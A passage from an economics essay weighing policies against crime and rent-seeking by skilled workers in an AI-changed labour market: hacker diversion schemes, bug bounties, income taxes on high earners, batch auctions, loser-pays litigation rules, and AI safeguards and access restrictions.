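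It is unknown whether the scheme works. The Hague University of Applied Sciences evaluated it after 14 pilot programmes by interviewing 28 people, including developers, referrers and participants. The evaluation found that the scheme was still under development and its content varied between participants. Interviews can help improve such a scheme, but they cannot establish how many participants would have stopped hacking without it.

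The National Crime Agency found that people referred to its own Cyber Prevent programme between December 2017 and April 2025 reoffended less than offenders nationally, according to AMLP Forum's *NCA finds that its Cyber Prevent reoffending initiative is associated with reduced reoffending rates*. The national rates are 32.9% within a year for juveniles and 25.8% for adults, but they include burglars and violent offenders. A teenager whom police refer for a first computer offence might have been less likely to reoffend anyway. Reoffending figures also exclude hackers whom the police never catch.

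Among other young offenders, the Youth Endowment Fund's *Support, not prosecution, cuts child reoffending, global review finds* reports that informal diversion reduced reoffending by an average of 30% across nine studies, and formal diversion by an average of 14% across 35. The charity's *Informal Pre Court Diversion Technical Report* (2025) rates confidence in the informal diversion findings at only two out of five.

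Diversion can also backfire. In *The effects of a restorative justice programme*, Groot and Maassen van den Brink used an experiment that randomly assigned young Dutch offenders to such a programme. Participation raised the chance of reoffending within a year by 39%, from 17.1% to about 23.8%. The programme was not designed for hackers, but the result is a good reason to test Hack_Right with a control group before expanding it.

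Diversion places little burden on legitimate users, apart from the time spent by companies that take participants. The main difficulty may be finding these young people work afterwards, since AI is replacing some of the junior security staff whose jobs they would hope to get.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reward a company pays outsiders who report a security flaw instead of exploiting it. Bounties raise the payoff from defensive work, and someone who has lost a job can earn them without finding an employer.

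Becker's formula can help predict when a bounty might change someone's mind. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of punishment made a $100,000 fraud worth $60,000 to the programmer. If she finds a flaw that would let her steal the same sum at the same risk, a $20,000 bounty is enough only if she would give up more than $40,000 to avoid stealing. If the chance of punishment is 25%, stealing is worth nothing to her, and almost any bounty is enough. Bounties should therefore work best where police catch hackers, and worst in countries where police ignore crimes against foreigners.

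A bounty also has to cover the cost of searching. In the smart-contract test, it cost $3,476 to run the AI agents, which found flaws worth $3,694. An honest searcher paid a tenth of that value would have received $369 and lost more than $3,000 overall. Cheaper and better AI makes a bounty more likely to cover the cost, but it also makes it easy to send companies plausible reports of flaws that don't exist, which their staff then have to check.

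The number of people who claim bounties is weak evidence that bounties prevent crime, because many of them would never have stolen anything.

### Taxing high incomes

Income tax can affect career choices because it reduces pay but not the pleasure of a job. Suppose a graduate could earn $400,000 in finance or $150,000 in research, and would give up to $160,000 a year in take-home pay to do research. Without tax, finance pays $250,000 more, so she chooses finance. A 40% tax shrinks the difference to $150,000, so she chooses research.

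In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) estimated how much a tax system built on this idea could achieve. They first collected estimates of how much each profession adds to or takes from other people's wealth, beyond what its members earn. The table gives the main estimates from a 2015 version of the paper, which uses American data for 2005.

| Profession | Effect on others, as a share of all income | Effect on others per dollar earned |
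|---|---|---|
| Research | +16.7% | +$9.28 |
| Teaching | +7.3% | +$2.28 |
| Engineering | +0.6% | +$0.15 |
| Law | −0.2% | −$0.10 |
| Finance | −1.4% | −$0.33 |

They set the effect at zero for management, medicine, sales and several other professions, mostly because they found no clear evidence either way. They then simulated how people would choose professions under different taxes and searched for the rates that would make society best off overall, ignoring any wish to redistribute income.

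The best rates were slightly negative (a small subsidy) on income up to $100,000 and rose to 37% on income above $1 million. Compared with having no income tax, this system made people 1.2% better off but moved few of them between professions. The share of skilled workers in finance fell from 5.7% to 5.3%, and the share in research rose from 5.9% to 6.2%. The share in medicine changed more than either, falling from 4.7% to 3.2%, because a surgeon and a trader with the same income pay the same income tax.

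Paying researchers more had a far larger effect. In one simulation, the best subsidy roughly quadrupled their pay, drew 45% of all skilled workers into research and made people 37% better off. Lockwood and colleagues warn against taking such figures literally, because they are far outside the range of the data. People would also have a strong incentive to call themselves researchers.

The inputs are uncertain too. The figure for research is based on how much people value the longer lives made possible by medical research, but the model applies it to every professor and scientist. The figures for law and engineering come from Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's comparison of countries, which supports them only weakly. The figure for finance counts all the extra fees investors pay for active management as waste. With a lower estimate for research, the best top tax rate falls from 37% to 24%. The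 rate rises to 60% if managers gain largely at others' expense, and falls to about 12% if people who excel in one profession tend to be less good at others, since few top earners would then switch professions.

Income tax might also make fraud more attractive, because fraudsters seldom declare their takings. The programmer in the earlier example kept her $90,000 job because fraud was worth only $60,000 to her. After a 35% tax she would take home $58,500, slightly less than fraud was worth.

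### When rent-seekers take from one another

Rothschild and Scheuer (2015), in *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking*, study income taxes when the tax office can't tell rent-seeking from productive work. They show that the best tax correction usually differs from the average loss rent-seeking causes per dollar of income, because the tax also changes the pay in each activity. For example, if a fifth of all income comes from rent-seeking and 70 cents of every dollar earned that way is someone else's loss, the average loss is 14% of income, but the best correction is usually higher or lower than 14%.

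Imagine 100 traders who each work 50 hours a week competing for prizes worth $50 million a year in total, so that each earns $500,000. A higher tax leads them all to cut back to 40 hours. The prizes are still worth $50 million, so each trader still earns $500,000 before tax, and trading now pays 25% more per hour. An engineer undecided between engineering and trading now has more reason to choose trading. The best tax is therefore below the obvious rate, and in their model it can be zero.

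If rent-seekers mostly take from producers instead, the best tax is above the obvious rate. When lawyers spend less time suing manufacturers, for example, manufacturing becomes more profitable and attracts people. To set the tax, a government would therefore need to know who loses from rent-seeking as well as how much. In a 2011 version of the paper, Rothschild and Scheuer found that the best top rates could be modest even if every high earner was an unproductive rent-seeker, because the work of existing rent-seekers keeps the rewards low for anyone who might join them.

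Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. When Lockwood and colleagues assumed that people in finance harm only each other, the best top tax rate in their model fell from 37% to 27.5%, a smaller drop than models with only two activities imply. They attribute the smaller drop to the larger number of professions in their model, where the biggest effects come from teachers and researchers.

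### Changing the rules of trading

Governments can make a contest less rewarding instead of taxing the winner. In the trading races described earlier, a firm can win by being five millionths of a second faster than its rivals. A *frequent batch auction* would remove most of that advantage. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carry out all the trades at a single price.

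In the earlier example, the profit went to the first firm to act on the news that a dealer's £10.00 shares were now worth £10.01. In a batch auction, several firms would probably see the news before the batch closed and would have to outbid each other until the price approached £10.01. A lead of five millionths of a second would matter only if the news arrived that close to the end of the batch, which would happen about once in 20,000 times.

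Batch auctions lower the payoff from one kind of rent-seeking without taxing the useful work of dealers. Investors would wait up to a tenth of a second, which few would notice. But a firm that trades on several exchanges at once would find it harder to coordinate its orders. The estimate that ending the races would make prompt trading about 17% cheaper comes from measuring races in London, not from a trial of batch auctions. It is even less certain how many engineers would leave trading, since firms could still compete to predict prices.

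### Changing the rules of litigation

Courts could respond to the growth in AI-assisted lawsuits by raising filing fees. In the earlier example, AI made it $2,400 cheaper to sue without a lawyer, which lowered the smallest claim worth bringing from $10,000 to $2,000. A filing fee of $2,400 would restore the old threshold. But it would also stop a tenant with $5,000 of real damage from suing, and a landlord who knew this would have less reason to prevent the damage.

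A loser-pays rule, under which the loser covers the winner's legal costs, separates strong claims from weak ones better than a rule under which each side pays its own. Suppose a plaintiff has a 20% chance of winning $10,000, and a lawsuit would cost the plaintiff $1,500 and the defendant $3,000. If each side pays its own costs, the plaintiff can expect to gain $500. If the loser pays for both, the plaintiff can expect to lose $1,600 and will probably drop the claim. If the chance of winning is 80%, the loser-pays rule raises the expected gain from $6,500 to $7,100.

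The rule can also make the remaining lawsuits more expensive. In a Tullock contest over $10,000, two equal sides spend $2,500 each. If the loser has to repay a fraction *k* of the winner's costs, each side's best response rises to

$2,500 / (1 − *k*)

With half the costs at stake, each side spends $5,000 and expects to gain nothing, so both have a strong reason to settle. As the fraction approaches one, spending in the formula grows without limit. Florida applied a loser-pays rule to medical malpractice suits in the early 1980s, and the economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes found signs of both effects. Plaintiffs dropped more claims, and defendants spent more on the cases that went ahead.

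Loser-pays rules are hardest on people with good but uncertain claims and few savings, who can't risk paying a large company's lawyers. They also have little effect on plaintiffs with no money, since the winner can't collect from them. AI could make the latter problem worse by letting people file many weak claims at almost no cost to themselves.

### Safeguards, access and support

Model safeguards mainly affect how far AI can substitute for skilled people in crime. As the forum discussions suggest, they probably hold back beginners more than experts, so gangs still need skilled people. Safeguards also hinder honest users, because a question about how to break into a network looks much the same whether a thief or the network's administrator asks it.

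Access rules offer the most capable security tools only to people who can prove that they do legitimate work. Defenders then get stronger tools than most criminals, which lowers the payoff from attacking. But an established security company can prove its purpose far more easily than a self-taught 24-year-old looking for her first job. If employers expect applicants to know the restricted tools, the rule could shut out the people it is most important to draw into legal work. A gang could also steal or rent an approved user's account.

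Support for displaced workers has better evidence, although the evidence doesn't come from programmers. In Brazil, unemployment benefits offset the rise in prosecutions after a layoff for as long as the payments lasted. Taxpayers bear the cost, and some recipients may take longer to find a job. Graduates who were never hired also don't qualify for benefits tied to a previous job. Paid training in responding to cyberattacks would reach some of them, and at least one company ran out of staff for this work in October 2026. But graduates would need months to learn it, and by then AI agents may be able to handle the simpler cases.
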